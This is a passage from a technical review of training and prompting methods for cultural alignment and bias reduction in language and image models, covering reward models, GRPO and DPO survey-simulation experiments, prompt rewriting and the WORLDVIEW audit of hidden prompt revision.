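Users asking for advice rarely state the relevant custom. *CRISP*, by Yuan, Ye and colleagues (2026), trains a reward model for such cases. The researchers took 1,629 norms from existing datasets and had language models write scenes in which each norm matters but is not stated. One model then tried to answer without seeing the norm, and another checked whether the scene gave enough clues without giving the norm away. This produced 4,192 questions about 19 cultures.

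Various language models answered the questions, and GPT, which was given the norm, scored the answers from 1 to 5. Pairs of answers with different scores were used to train a reward model with the Bradley–Terry loss. This model receives the culture, the scene, the question and the answer, but not the norm. In one example, colleagues in Germany give someone a farewell present, and the norm is to open it at once. General reward models gave a higher score to thanking everyone warmly and opening it later in private, which is polite but violates the norm. CRISP gave a higher score to opening it at once.

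To test this more widely, the researchers had reward models pick the best of 16 answers. On CultureForest, an existing benchmark, seven general reward models chose answers that averaged between 54.5 and 56.2, slightly worse than the 56.9 for random choice. CRISP's choices averaged 60.2. They then used the rewards to train language models with GRPO. For Qwen3-4B, the results were:

| Reward used in training | NormCompass (1–5) | CultureForest | Cultural knowledge |
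|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.27 | 56.2 | 73.1 |
| Skywork, a general reward model | 3.52 | 24.0 | 76.7 |
| CRISP | 3.69 | 57.6 | 80.2 |
| CRISP and a second reward for using the norm | 3.86 | 60.3 | 77.9 |

NormCompass favours CRISP because its 222 questions are the team's own and GPT provided both its scores and the training labels. The gain on CultureForest is smaller but more convincing. The collapse with Skywork is harder to interpret because the model's cultural knowledge improved at the same time. The model may have started writing answers in a form the test could not score, which is how Yuan and colleagues explain a much smaller drop in another model.

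The benefit also varied between models. CRISP alone left Qwen3-8B's CultureForest score unchanged at 60.1, while a weaker model's score rose from 39.9 to 51.8. Within NormCompass, answers improved most where the original model had missed the norm. They became slightly worse where it had already identified the norm clearly, though the second reward reduced this decline.

CulFiT and CRISP are thus the two methods here that their developers used to train a generator, and both produce text.

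### Several rewards at once

A score for culture alone would not keep answers fluent or relevant, so developers usually add up several rewards. Deng and Ji (2025), in *Multi-Reward GRPO Fine-Tuning for De-biasing Large Language Models*, trained Llama 3.1 to avoid regional, ethnic and occupational prejudice found in China. A classifier gives each answer a fairness score, the probability that the answer is neutral. Five other scores make up a form score:

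form = 0.30 × relevance + 0.25 × length + 0.20 × originality + 0.15 × fluency + 0.10 × lack of repetition

Originality here means not copying the question. The total reward is a weighted average of form and fairness whose weights change during training. Form counts twice as much as fairness at first, the same in the middle, and slightly more than half as much at the end.

This schedule can reverse the ranking of two answers. Suppose a user asks about people from a certain province. One answer is detailed and well written but repeats a stereotype, and it scores 0.75 for form and 0.60 for fairness. The other is neutral but vague, and it scores 0.50 for form and 0.95 for fairness.

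| Stage of training | Weight of form | Weight of fairness | Stereotyped answer | Vague answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Middle | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| Late | 0.8 | 1.4 | 0.65 | 0.79 |

The ranking changes when the weight of fairness exceeds about 71% of the weight of form. If form dominates, the model learns to express prejudice fluently, but too much weight on fairness can make a harmless sentence that ignores the question score higher than a useful answer.

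Deng and Ji report that fairness rose from 0.74 to 0.93, while fluency stayed about the same (0.88 and 0.87) and relevance rose from 0.81 to 0.84. The fairness figure probably comes from the same classifier as the reward, so it may overstate the improvement. They tested only this schedule and did not examine what happens when one reward dominates.

Reward weights can also be misleading, because a reward's influence in GRPO depends on how much it varies within a group. *MO-GRPO* (2025) shows that the advantage is biased towards the reward with the highest variance, which can lead the model to exploit that reward and neglect the others. If a score for visual appeal has a standard deviation of 1 and an unrelated cultural score has one of 0.1, appeal accounts for 99% of the combined reward's variance even with equal weights. In a three-reward example in *CorrGRPO* (2026), one reward accounts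 for 91%.

*GDPO* (2026) identifies another problem with adding up rewards first. Suppose one answer fails on both fluency and culture, and the other succeeds on one of them. The totals are 0 and 1, and the advantages are −1 and 1. If the second answer succeeds on both, the totals are 0 and 2, but the advantages are still −1 and 1, so the additional success does not increase its advantage.

*MO-GRPO* and *GDPO* standardise each reward separately before adding them up. In the last example, the better answer then gets 1 for one success and 2 for two. The weights also come closer to reflecting each reward's actual influence. However, separate standardisation enlarges a tiny, accidental difference in a cultural score, just as it enlarged the difference between the wedding dresses. It works best when the cultural score measures small differences reliably, and the evidence from CULTIVate gives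 little reason to assume that it does.

### Whose judgments count

Malakouti and colleagues recruited annotators by nationality, which at least ensures some experience of the country, but people from the same country often disagreed. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance, agreement ranged from 0.15 to 0.62 across countries. It was slightly higher on average in the Global South (0.35) than in the Global North (0.28).

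A Bradley–Terry model gives each output a single score, so it cannot represent two groups with opposite views. If 70% of annotators always choose a picture of a wedding with a religious ceremony and 30% always choose one without, the picture with the ceremony scores 0.85 higher. Reinforcement learning then favours the ceremony for every user, including those who would have chosen the other picture. Recruiting more annotators from the same country would only make the estimate of this difference more precise.

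Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, measured differences in values among more than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. The average difference between demographic groups within a culture was 0.306, not far below the 0.354 between cultures. Small groups have noisier averages, which probably inflates the within-culture figure, but annotators who are all young and urban would still be a poor sample of their culture.

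The wording of the question also matters. Yao and colleagues asked participants both what they personally valued and what they thought their community expected, and the answers differed. Asking how well a picture shows a wedding "in your country" invites people to answer based on what their community expects, which may favour well-known customs over what people now do. Asking only which output is better lets people judge on other grounds, such as helpfulness. In an existing set of conversations about values and controversial topics, 11.4% of users' explanations for their choices mentioned values, while 55.7% mentioned helpfulness.

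Replacing people with a language model, as CRISP does for its training labels, saves money but can narrow the range of views. Yuan and colleagues found that GPT agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other (0.73 against 0.70), but that test involved judging answers against a stated norm, which leaves less room for disagreement. When Yao and colleagues had language models imitate members of the four cultures, the models' answers varied less than those of real people. The answers usually matched those of adults under 45 better than those of older adults and, in Singapore, those of the three largest ethnic groups better than those of smaller groups such as Eurasians.

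Developers often remove disagreement from the data before training. Chang and Chen dropped about 9% of their pairs because the human ratings were too close, and CRISP leaves out ties. This reduces noise, but some close ratings reflect two equally good customs. If Iranian annotators split evenly between a meal at a table and one around a *sofreh*, keeping the pair would teach the reward model to score them equally. Without the pair, any difference between their scores depends on what the model learned from other pairs, and GRPO may treat that accidental difference as a clear preference. For survey questions, developers can avoid choosing a winner by basing the reward on how often people give each answer.

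## Fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning compared on one survey

A reward based on how often people give each answer can reduce disagreement, even though it may seem like a way to preserve it. Ziaei tested such a reward alongside supervised fine-tuning (SFT), DPO and GRPO with a reward for accuracy. All four training runs started from the same language model, Qwen 3.5 9B, and used the same World Values Survey respondents, so differences between the results are easier to trace to the training method than when each method has its own model and data.

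### Fifteen questions for training and six for testing

The respondents came from five Western countries (Australia, Germany, Great Britain, the Netherlands and the United States) and seven others (Bangladesh, Brazil, China, Ethiopia, Indonesia, Kenya and Nigeria). The model received a description of each person in about 60 words and had to answer as that person with a single number. The description gave the person's age, sex, country and religion, and indicated how traditional, trusting and active in community life they were.

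The 15 training questions covered subjects such as happiness, trust in neighbours and whether divorce is justifiable. The six test questions asked about the importance of family, whether men make better political leaders, confidence in religious institutions, confidence in the government, and whether homosexuality and wife-beating are justifiable. Ziaei tested the models on 10,000 respondent-question pairs.

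SFT used 100,000 survey answers. DPO used 100,000 pairs of answers to the same question. The preferred answer was the respondent's own, and the rejected one was a different answer that someone else had given. The two GRPO runs used 50,000 examples each, with eight sampled answers per prompt. In the first run, an exact match with the respondent's answer earned 1 point, and any other answer lost points in proportion to its distance from the respondent's. In the second, an answer earned more if more people in the respondent's country had chosen it.

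| Training | Accuracy | Dispersion retention | Wasserstein-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.4% | 0.73 | 1.01 |
| SFT | 52.9% | 0.68 | 0.89 |
| DPO | 53.0% | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| GRPO, accuracy reward | 38.6% | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| GRPO, frequency reward | 47.5% | 0.21 | 0.84 |

SFT and DPO raised accuracy by more than 14 percentage points but made the answers somewhat less varied. DPO's answers still came closest to the human distributions, because much of the untrained model's variation did not match the variation in human answers. The frequency reward also brought answers closer to the human ones on average, but it removed most of the variety within countries.

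SFT and DPO were only about as accurate as giving everyone the most common answer to each question, which would score 52.6%. Nearly all the improvement in accuracy came from two questions. SFT raised accuracy from 9.9% to 60.6% on homosexuality and from 18.5% to 58.4% on wife-beating, while accuracy on whether men make better leaders fell from 31.9% to 24.1%. The training data included a question about divorce with the same wording and ten-point scale as the two that improved, so the model may mainly have learned how people use that scale.

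### Why the frequency reward favours a single answer

Suppose that 60% of people choose answer A and 40% choose B, and that each answer earns its share as a reward. If the model chooses A with probability q, its average reward is

0.6q + 0.4(1 − q) = 0.4 + 0.2q.

Always choosing A gives an expected reward of 0.60, while matching the human split gives 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. Any increase in q raises the reward, so the best strategy is always to choose A, even if people split 51 to 49.

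Ziaei divided each share by the share of the most common answer. The two strategies then receive rewards of 1.00 and 0.87, so their order is unchanged. The KL penalty, which penalizes the model for moving away from its starting point, is too weak to preserve the split. With Ziaei's setting of β = 0.04 and a model that starts at 50:50, the best policy would choose A about 4,000 times as often as B.

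As with pictures scored one at a time, an answer earns the same amount however often the model already gives it.

### Why the accuracy reward changed so little

Ziaei attributes the lack of improvement to noise in the survey data. Two people with the same description may give different answers, so an answer that earns a point for one loses points for the other, and training doesn't push the model consistently toward either answer.

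This explanation is incomplete. If 60% of the people with a given description choose A, A still gets a higher average reward, so noise should slow training but still let it move the model toward A. SFT also learned from individual answers with the same noise. Another possible cause is that GRPO learns nothing from a prompt when all eight sampled answers are the same.

Identical answers would have weakened the frequency reward too, yet that reward changed the model a great deal. It gave an answer the same value for every respondent in a country, which removes much of the noise. Ziaei also ran it with batches eight times as large, so the reward was not the only difference between the two runs.

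An accuracy reward can work when the target is more consistent. In *Reasoning Boosts Opinion Alignment in LLMs*, Berdoz, Billeter and colleagues (2026) trained a separate model for each of 21 American voters, 18 Swiss candidates and six German parties, so each question had one right answer. The models wrote a short rationale before choosing. SFT followed by GRPO gave the best results in eight of nine combinations of model and dataset. For Llama 3.1 8B and the Swiss candidates, SFT alone scored 63.4, GRPO alone 55.1, and the two together 66.9, on a scale where random answers score 50.

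These scores are rough because there are only 12 test questions per Swiss candidate. The approach also sidesteps the problem of spread, since the variety comes from having one model per person. Berdoz and colleagues say training enough models for a representative sample would currently cost too much.

*FairReason* (2025) similarly found that reinforcement learning did better than two other training methods on multiple-choice tests of social bias. Unlike a survey of opinions, these tests have a correct answer for every question.

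### Rewards that favour matching the population

To favour a match, the reward for an answer has to fall as the model gives it more often. Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally-Verifiable Rewards for Human-Behavior Simulation*, subtract the model's current share from the human share:

reward = human share − model's share.

If people split 60 to 40 and the model chooses A 90% of the time, the reward for A is 0.6 − 0.9 = −0.3 and the reward for B is 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3, so training makes B more common. Once the model reaches 60 to 40, both rewards are zero and training stops shifting its answers. For answers on an ordered scale, a version of this reward compares cumulative shares. Each batch contains only 16 prompts, too few to estimate the model's shares, so the program keeps a running average of them for each question and demographic group.

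Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on a survey of Americans, using this reward plus one for accuracy. The average distance between the model's answers and the human ones was 34.5% lower on the training questions and 14.6% lower on new ones than with the accuracy reward alone. Accuracy hardly changed. With both rewards it was 52.4% on the training questions and 53.1% on the new ones, compared with 51.6% and 53.5% with the accuracy reward alone.

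However, the accuracy reward can cancel the effect of the other reward. In the example above, if the respondent chose A, then A gets a total reward of 0.7 and B gets 0.3. If the respondent chose B, A gets −0.3 and B gets 1.3. The respondent's answer gets the higher reward in both cases, as it would with the accuracy reward alone, and GRPO's standardisation then removes the size of the gap. On questions with two options, the added reward should therefore have almost no effect unless the model is very far from the human split. It can make a difference on questions with more options, where it ranks the wrong answers against each other.

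Ma and colleagues also fine-tuned the model directly on each group's distribution of answers. This brought the model's overall answer shares much closer to the human ones than reinforcement learning did, but the model barely distinguished between groups. The correlation between the model's group differences and the real ones was 0.08, compared with 0.22 before training and 0.33 with the combined reward.

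Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning on World Values Survey data from 14 countries in *ACE-Align*. Their GRPO reward for an answer is the logarithm of the ratio of its human share to its share of the model's sampled answers. Ignoring a small smoothing term, A would get a reward of ln(0.6/0.9) = −0.41 and B would get ln(0.4/0.1) = 1.39 in the same example. They also tried a frequency reward with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), an older method that compares each reward with a learned estimate instead of a group average.

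The table shows average scores when the description gives a person's country and two other details, such as sex and education. A score of 100 would mean a perfect match with the human distributions.

| Training | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.29 | 78.70 |
| SFT on the most common answer | 80.02 | 79.59 |
| DPO | 81.59 | 78.25 |
| PPO, frequency reward | 80.24 | 76.48 |
| GRPO, log-ratio reward | 83.61 | 78.35 |
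| ACE-Align | 85.80 | 83.48 |

The frequency reward lowered both models' scores, as the derivation would suggest. The log-ratio reward raised only Llama's score, and almost nine-tenths of that improvement came from Egypt, Ethiopia and Nigeria. Luo and colleagues tested the models on those three countries with held-out data from the World Values Survey, which also supplied the training data. They used a different survey for the other 11 countries, where the average gain was only 0.4 points.

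ACE-Align, the paper's own method, trains the model in two steps without reinforcement learning. It first fine-tunes the model on the most common answers. It then changes one detail in a description, such as rural to urban, and trains the model's probabilities to shift as much as the survey answers do. Survey questions have a short list of options, unlike stories and pictures, so developers can compare the model's whole distribution with the survey's without sampling answers and scoring them.

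### Loss of spread in a 70B model

Ziaei also followed a much larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, through several stages of general training. The starting model had been trained only to continue text. Tulu 3, a public series of models built on it, adds SFT on instructions, then DPO, then reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Finally, Ziaei trained the version from the DPO stage further, using DPO on the survey.

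| Version | Accuracy | Dispersion retention, all countries | Western countries | Other countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 50.3% | 1.22 | 1.21 | 1.22 |
| After instruction tuning | 51.2% | 0.59 | 0.81 | 0.43 |
| After general DPO | 49.7% | 0.64 | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| After general reinforcement learning | 50.6% | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.45 |
| General DPO version, then survey DPO | 57.9% | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.33 |

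Half of the spread disappeared during instruction tuning, before the survey training began, and accuracy rose by less than one point. Some of the lost spread was probably error, since the original model's answers varied more than people's did and its average error fell from 1.12 to 0.93 scale points. The original model also needed a different prompt format because it did not support chat, which could have affected the size of the drop. Neither point readily explains why the loss was so much greater outside the West. In the smaller Qwen model, the gap between the two groups of countries was never more than 0.08, so these training methods do not inevitably produce a large gap.

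After survey training, the large model kept 11% of the spread of human answers in Nigeria and 16% in Ethiopia, compared with 70 to 87% in the Western countries. Yet its accuracy was higher for Nigeria (60.9%) than for the United States (53.1%), so a developer who looked only at accuracy would conclude that the model represented Nigerians better than Americans.

This model also predicted "never justifiable" for all 1,544 respondents to the question about wife-beating. It was right for about 79% of them but missed variation in several countries besides Kenya. On the ten-point scale, Nigerians averaged 2.23 and Bangladeshis 2.31. Ziaei thinks the model learned the socially desirable answer, and GPT-4o gave the same uniform response without any survey training. The smaller Qwen model kept almost exactly the human spread on this question after DPO (1.02), so survey training with DPO does not always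 produce a uniform answer.

DPO does strongly favour majorities in theory, however. If people split 60 to 40, A is the preferred answer in 60% of the pairs. The loss is lowest when

β × change in the log odds of A = ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41.

Ziaei set β to 0.05, so the log odds would have to rise by 8.1, which multiplies the odds of choosing A by about 3,300. A model that started at 50:50 would then almost never choose B. Training may stop well before this point, but it pushes in that direction. The loss for SFT on the individual answers is lowest when the model chooses A 60% of the time and B 40%. Ziaei's argument that this loss leads the model to predict the average answer is therefore mistaken, because it applies to squared error.

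The main results do not show whether SFT preserved the split in the model's probabilities. Ziaei had every model give its most likely answer, so a model's answers could vary only because the descriptions differed.

Ziaei estimated how much spread the descriptions justify by averaging the answers of people with nearly identical descriptions. A model that always predicted this average would have a dispersion retention of about 0.31. Nigeria's score of 0.11 is far below its own benchmark of 0.31, so the model did not reproduce even the differences that the descriptions explain. Ethiopia and Kenya also scored below their benchmarks, while Great Britain scored 0.87 against a benchmark of 0.35.

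A model that gives one fixed answer per description can reach the British figure only if its answers vary more between descriptions than the average answers of the people who fit them, so the figure isn't necessarily better. Some of the extra variation comes from choosing whole numbers instead of averages. The rest could be stereotyping, with the model treating a person's religion or trust in others as a better guide to their opinions than it is.

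### Raising the temperature and mixing two models

Raising the temperature, which makes a model choose less likely answers more often, restored little of the variety. This suggests that training had done more than make the models somewhat too confident. Ziaei raised the temperature from 0 to 1; at 1, a model gives each answer as often as its probabilities imply. Only 3.7% of the large model's answers changed, and dispersion retention rose from 0.50 to 0.51. For the Qwen model trained with DPO, 7.1% changed and dispersion retention rose from 0.62 to 0.65, but the distance from the human distributions stayed at 0.73.

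The DPO calculation may explain why this had so little effect. Temperature divides the log odds, so bringing odds of 3,300:1 back to 60:40 would take a temperature of about 20. At that temperature, a model writing whole sentences would produce nonsense. Ziaei did not test temperatures above 1 or repeat the experiment with the SFT model, for which sampling should in theory help most.

Mixing in a second model worked better. Ziaei replaced the large model's answer for a randomly chosen 5% of respondents with one from a Qwen 3.5 9B model that had not been trained on the survey. On held-out data, dispersion retention rose from 0.51 to 0.62 and the Wasserstein distance fell from 0.54 to 0.51, while accuracy dropped from 58.3% to 57.0%. Dispersion retention rose from 0.13 to 0.36 for Nigeria and from 0.29 to 0.53 for Indonesia.

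The improvement in spread overstates the benefit of mixing, because a few extreme answers can increase a standard deviation a lot. If 95% of simulated Nigerians said that wife-beating is never justifiable and 5% said that it always is, the standard deviation would be 1.96, almost the same as the real figure of 1.99, even though all the moderate answers would be missing. The small fall in Wasserstein distance is better evidence that mixing helped, but it suggests that the benefit was slight.

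### How far the comparison extends

Six test questions are too few to establish a general ranking of SFT, DPO and GRPO, especially when two questions account for nearly all the gains in accuracy. All prompts were in English, although many respondents answered the survey in other languages. Two test questions also contributed to the measures of values in the personal descriptions, but leaving them out did not change the overall trade-off between accuracy and spread. Ziaei tried reinforcement learning only on the smaller model, with half as many examples as SFT and DPO. The answers were single numbers, so the results may not carry over to longer text or images.

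Evidence from another survey suggests that the loss of minority views is not specific to Ziaei's setup. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, trained three language models on answers from pairs of American groups, such as Democrats and Republicans. They varied one group's share of the training examples from 0 to 100% and compared SFT alone with SFT followed by DPO, GRPO or both. On questions the training data covered, every sequence, even SFT alone, made the model favour the larger group more than the data did. This also happened when they measured the model's full probabilities instead of its top answer. Training therefore may not reach the right split even when the loss function is lowest there.

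Sequences that ended with GRPO exaggerated the majority least. Liu and colleagues suggest that GRPO gives a model less to learn from when most sampled answers agree. If so, the result is less encouraging than it seems, because the models had learned from balanced data before the last stage and would stay balanced if that stage changed them very little. In another experiment, with models that already favoured one party, some sequences with GRPO could not restore balance whatever mix of answers the researchers used, while a second round of SFT always could.

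Reinforcement learning also had no consistent advantage in older work on debiasing text. In *Do the Right Thing, Just Debias! Multi-Category Bias Mitigation Using LLMs*, Roy, Khanna and colleagues (2024) trained a model to rewrite biased sentences. Adding PPO after SFT clearly helped in one of four combinations of training and test data.

None of these studies includes adversarial debiasing. The closest comparison, in Mahesh's *Compositional Bias Control in Large Language Models* (2025), concerns gender and occupations. Llama 3.1 8B had to complete sentences such as "The nurse was" with at least one word from a list of assertive traits and one from a list of caring traits. It succeeded 99.87% of the time after SFT, about 4.5% after DPO and 0.09% after iterative nullspace projection. This last method repeatedly finds the direction in the model's internal representation that best predicts gender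 and removes it. It has much the same aim as adversarial debiasing but doesn't train the model against an adversary.

Mahesh concludes that removing the gender signal also removed most words for character traits, because 95% of the sentences contained no word from either list. But the prompt did not ask for such words, and three larger models without any debiasing left them out of 80 to 87% of their sentences. SFT also had an advantage because all its training sentences contained the required combination. The experiment therefore shows how easily a model learns a pattern from examples, but provides little evidence about how an adversary would affect the spread of opinion in Kenya or Nigeria.

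## Changing the prompt instead of the model

Most of the methods described so far change a model's weights, which requires training data, computing time and access to those weights. Rewriting the prompt requires none of these, so training is worthwhile only if it achieves something that a better prompt cannot. For example, if an image generator can't draw a *hangari*, a Korean vessel, from its name but can draw a large earthenware jar, the user can describe the jar instead.

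### Culture-TRIP: looking up the object first

Jeong, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Culture-TRIP*, automate this kind of description. Their program works in four steps:

1. It looks up the cultural object named in the prompt on Wikipedia, and searches the web if Wikipedia has too little.
2. A language model, Llama-3-70B, rewrites the prompt using the relevant facts.
3. The same model scores the new prompt from 0 to 10 on each of five criteria: clarity, historical background, purpose of the object, visual details such as colour and shape, and comparison with a familiar object.
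4. If the total is 40 or less out of 50, the model suggests improvements and the program returns to the second step. It stops after five rounds at the latest.

The image generator, Stable Diffusion 2, stays as it is. The loop scores only text, so a prompt can pass with 45 points and still produce the wrong picture.

For the evaluation, the researchers chose 25 objects, places and customs from each of eight countries. They recruited 66 people who were natives of one of these countries or had at least three years' experience of its culture. Most were aged 30 or under. Each person ranked 15 sets of four pictures from 1 (best) to 4. The average ranks were:

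| Prompt | Represents culture | Looks natural | Least offensive | Matches description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.73 | 2.76 | 2.81 | 2.53 |
| Retrieved facts added without rewriting | 2.53 | 2.69 | 2.60 | 2.66 |
| Rewritten, first three criteria | 2.56 | 2.38 | 2.46 | 2.51 |
| Rewritten, all five criteria | 2.18 | 2.18 | 2.13 | 2.30 |

Adding raw facts made pictures match their descriptions slightly less closely, probably because much of an encyclopedia article has nothing to do with appearance. The two visual criteria account for most of the improvement in cultural representation. The full method beat the original prompt in 61% of head-to-head comparisons.

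In a similar survey, SCoFT's fine-tuning improved the average rank for cultural representation more than twice as much. But a picture's rank depends on the other pictures in the set, and the two surveys used different generators and subjects, so this is only weak evidence that training works better.

Rewriting helped most with names that are rare in the generator's training captions. The improvement was about 11% higher for the rarer half of the names than for the more common half. But a rare name can refer to a familiar object. Ten of the 25 German entries fell into the rarest quarter, and the German list includes words such as *Bratpfanne* (frying pan). In such cases, rewriting may help mainly by translating the name.

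A simpler version also seems to help FLUX, a newer generator. *CulturalFrames* (2025) took the 20 lowest-scoring prompts from each of ten countries and had Gemini 2.5 Flash add details that generators tend to omit, such as cultural objects and family members. The average automatic score for FLUX's pictures rose from 7.3 to 8.4. Some of that rise would probably have happened anyway, because pictures chosen for their low scores tend to score higher on a second attempt.

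### Requests that the generator does not follow

A prompt can only work if the generator follows it. Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *IMPLICIT-Bench* with 1,831 scenes, each described by three prompts. One prompt leaves a characteristic open, another asks for the stereotypical version, and a third asks for the opposite. They chose scenes in which the public generator Qwen-Image tended towards the stereotype when the prompt left the characteristic open.

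In the scenes where Qwen-Image tended most strongly toward a stereotype, it followed 97% of requests for the stereotype but only 54% of requests for the opposite. When asked for the opposite, it still drew the stereotype in 31% of the pictures. For example, when the researchers asked for "a woman mover helping with relocation", every picture showed a man. In scenes where the generator had no such tendency, it followed each kind of request about 38% of the time, so the gap isn't simply due to some characteristics being harder to draw.

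Dai and colleagues also tried to correct the open prompts by rewriting them or adjusting their numerical encoding. A combined score for bias and prompt match rose by up to 9.5 points when they specified the stereotype to counter, but by at most 2.9 points when the program had to find it in a database. Much of the difficulty is therefore in identifying what to correct, which requires knowledge of the culture or group concerned.

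### KG-FairDiff: rewriting for balance

*KG-FairDiff* (2026) uses such a database to make pictures of people more varied. The database contains about 1,200 short statements describing stereotypes, their opposites and cultural practices. For each prompt, the program retrieves the five most relevant statements, and GPT-4o uses them to rewrite the prompt. If the user asked for "a female nurse", GPT-4o must keep "female". GPT-4o then scores the new prompt for bias, inclusiveness and cultural appropriateness. The program accepts the new prompt if it scores at least 0.75 and its similarity to the original is at least 0.80. Otherwise, the program tries again, up to five times.

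The researchers tested 100 prompts about occupations and used FairFace to classify the people in the pictures. The table gives the effective number of perceived racial groups, which is 7 if all seven of FairFace's groups are equally common and 1 if only one appears.

| Generator | Original prompts | Rewritten prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 1.56 | 2.82 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 2.21 | 2.63 |
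| Z-Image | 2.82 | 2.88 |
| Stable Diffusion Lightning | 3.38 | 3.92 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 3.55 | 3.28 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.73 | 3.19 |
| GPT-Image-1 | 3.97 | 3.52 |

Racial variety rose for the four public generators and fell for the three commercial ones, which started out more balanced than most of the others. (The figures for an eighth generator, GPT-5-image, are identical to those for GPT-Image-1, probably because of a copying error.) The researchers suspect that built-in diversity filters conflict with the descriptions added by the rewriter. Age variety, however, clearly rose for GPT-Image-1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

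Rewriting each prompt only once limits the variety of its pictures. If the program turns "a nurse" into "a middle-aged male nurse", every picture from that prompt should show a middle-aged man. Variety then comes from combining different prompts, as it partly did with MultiMaxPO. In a test with Stable Diffusion, the racial imbalance across all prompts together fell by 0.140, but the average imbalance within a prompt fell by only 0.037. Showing several groups for a single prompt would take several different rewrites.

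The database includes cultural practices, but the researchers did not measure whether the pictures showed them correctly. They also did not test GPT-4o without the database, so it is unclear how much the retrieved statements contribute.

### A debate between cultural personas

*Mitigating Cultural Bias in LLMs via Multi-Agent Cultural Debate* (Tan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) replaces a language model's single answer with a discussion. The same model plays five people, from Amsterdam, Guangzhou, Nairobi, Amman and Chennai. Each answers the question from their own background, then reads the other answers and revises their own to bring out what the cultures share. The model then combines the five revised answers into one, so each question takes eleven calls to the model instead of one.

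The researchers wrote 100 questions about food, festivals, etiquette and everyday habits, in English and Chinese. Language models judged whether each answer favoured a particular region. With GPT-4o answering in English, the share of answers without such a bias, averaged across eight judges, rose from 47.6% to 57.6%. When a panel of judges with different cultural personas voted, the share rose from 69% to 86%. In Chinese it rose only from 77% to 83%, which could be due to chance with 100 questions.

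These percentages are weak evidence of the true amount of bias because the judges disagreed so much. One judge found 10% of GPT-4o's original English answers unbiased, and another found 99%. The measure also favors general answers. The personas have to turn specific customs into general principles, so an answer stating only that families share a festive meal could count as unbiased without describing any culture well. However, some answers became richer. In one example, the debate added *mansaf*, a Jordanian dish, and *ugali*, an East African one.

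More discussion did not always help. In a separate test with one judge, the unbiased share was 53% after one round, 80% after two and 64% after three. Tan and colleagues ran each test only once, so some of this variation may be noise.

They also tested whether asking in Chinese would remove a Western bias. This mostly replaced it with an East Asian one. With the methods that used no cultural personas, 38 to 48% of answers favoured East Asia and 8 to 14% still favoured the West. The debate reduced the East Asian share to about 20%.

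### The WORLDVIEW audit of hidden rewriting

Many users of commercial image generators already have their prompts rewritten without asking for it. A language model expands or translates the request before the image generator receives it. Users usually can't turn this off, and the web interface doesn't show them the new text. *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems* (Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues, 2026) examined this step in three systems that show developers the rewritten prompt: OpenAI's DALL-E 3 and GPT-Image-1.5, and Google's Imagen 4.

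Their benchmark, WORLDVIEW, starts with 280 everyday subjects, such as "a living room", in 14 areas from housing to politics. Each appears once in English without a country and in 31 combinations of language and place, such as Italian and Italy, for a total of 8,960 prompts in 15 languages. Native speakers checked the translations.

The researchers first measured how much naming a place changes the rewritten prompt:

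markedness = 1 − similarity between the rewritten prompts with and without the place.

The United States had the lowest average in all three systems (0.21 to 0.31), followed by the United Kingdom. Finnish prompts about Finland reached 0.47. A high value isn't necessarily a fault, because a Finnish living room may well differ from a generic one. The low American values suggest that the systems' generic scenes are close to American ones, although the American prompts also had the advantage of being in the same language as the baseline.

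A second measure, flattening, shows whether the rewriter keeps adding the same few words. It averages the share of added vocabulary that is distinctive of the place and the share of prompts that contain at least one of the place's ten most distinctive words. If these are 18% and 90%, flattening is 0.54. Values were highest for Switzerland and the Nordic countries, where 77 to 96% of prompts contained at least one of the ten words, so flattening is not confined to poor or non-Western countries.

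The words are clichés, such as "alps", "chalet" and "fondue" for Switzerland, "pyramid" and "sphinx" for Egypt, and "sombrero" and "mariachi" for Mexico. DALL-E 3's rewriter placed an Australian opposition politician in front of the Sydney Opera House, with a koala in the foreground. When the prompt was "a family" and named no country, it specified an East Asian mother, a white father and three children, each of a different ethnicity.

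Urman and colleagues tested whether the rewriting causes stereotypes in the pictures by giving the original and rewritten versions of the same prompts to two public generators that have no rewriting step, FLUX.2 and SDXL Lightning. GPT-Image-1.5 produced the rewritten versions, and all other settings stayed the same. The test covered English prompts about the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and India. Another model described each picture, and the table shows how often certain words appeared in the descriptions.

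| Place and word | FLUX.2, original | FLUX.2, rewritten | SDXL, original | SDXL, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK: "union" (as in Union Jack) | 11.7% | 40.1% | 2.2% | 18.2% |
| UK: "decker" (as in double-decker) | 5.5% | 16.1% | 1.1% | 12.8% |
| Australia: "desert" | 0.0% | 14.3% | 1.5% | 9.6% |

Each generator received both the original and the rewritten prompts, so its own biases cannot explain these differences. The generators' biases do explain part of the result for India, where both generators drew markers such as the *bindi* and the *dhoti* even when given the original prompts. The rewriter added others, including marigolds and the Taj Mahal.

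A follow-up on Switzerland separated the effect of rewriting from that of language, and found that rewriting an English prompt alone introduced *lederhosen* and fondue. The causal evidence still covers only five countries and one rewriter. For the other places, the evidence shows only that rewritten prompts and pictures tend to share the same clichés.

### What hidden rewriting means for a trained generator

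Suppose developers train a generator to draw Swiss offices without mountains in the window. If the prompt rewriter adds "alpine" to the prompt, a generator that follows instructions well will draw the mountains again. Urman and colleagues conclude that correcting the image model alone may have limited effect, though they did not test a generator with cultural training.

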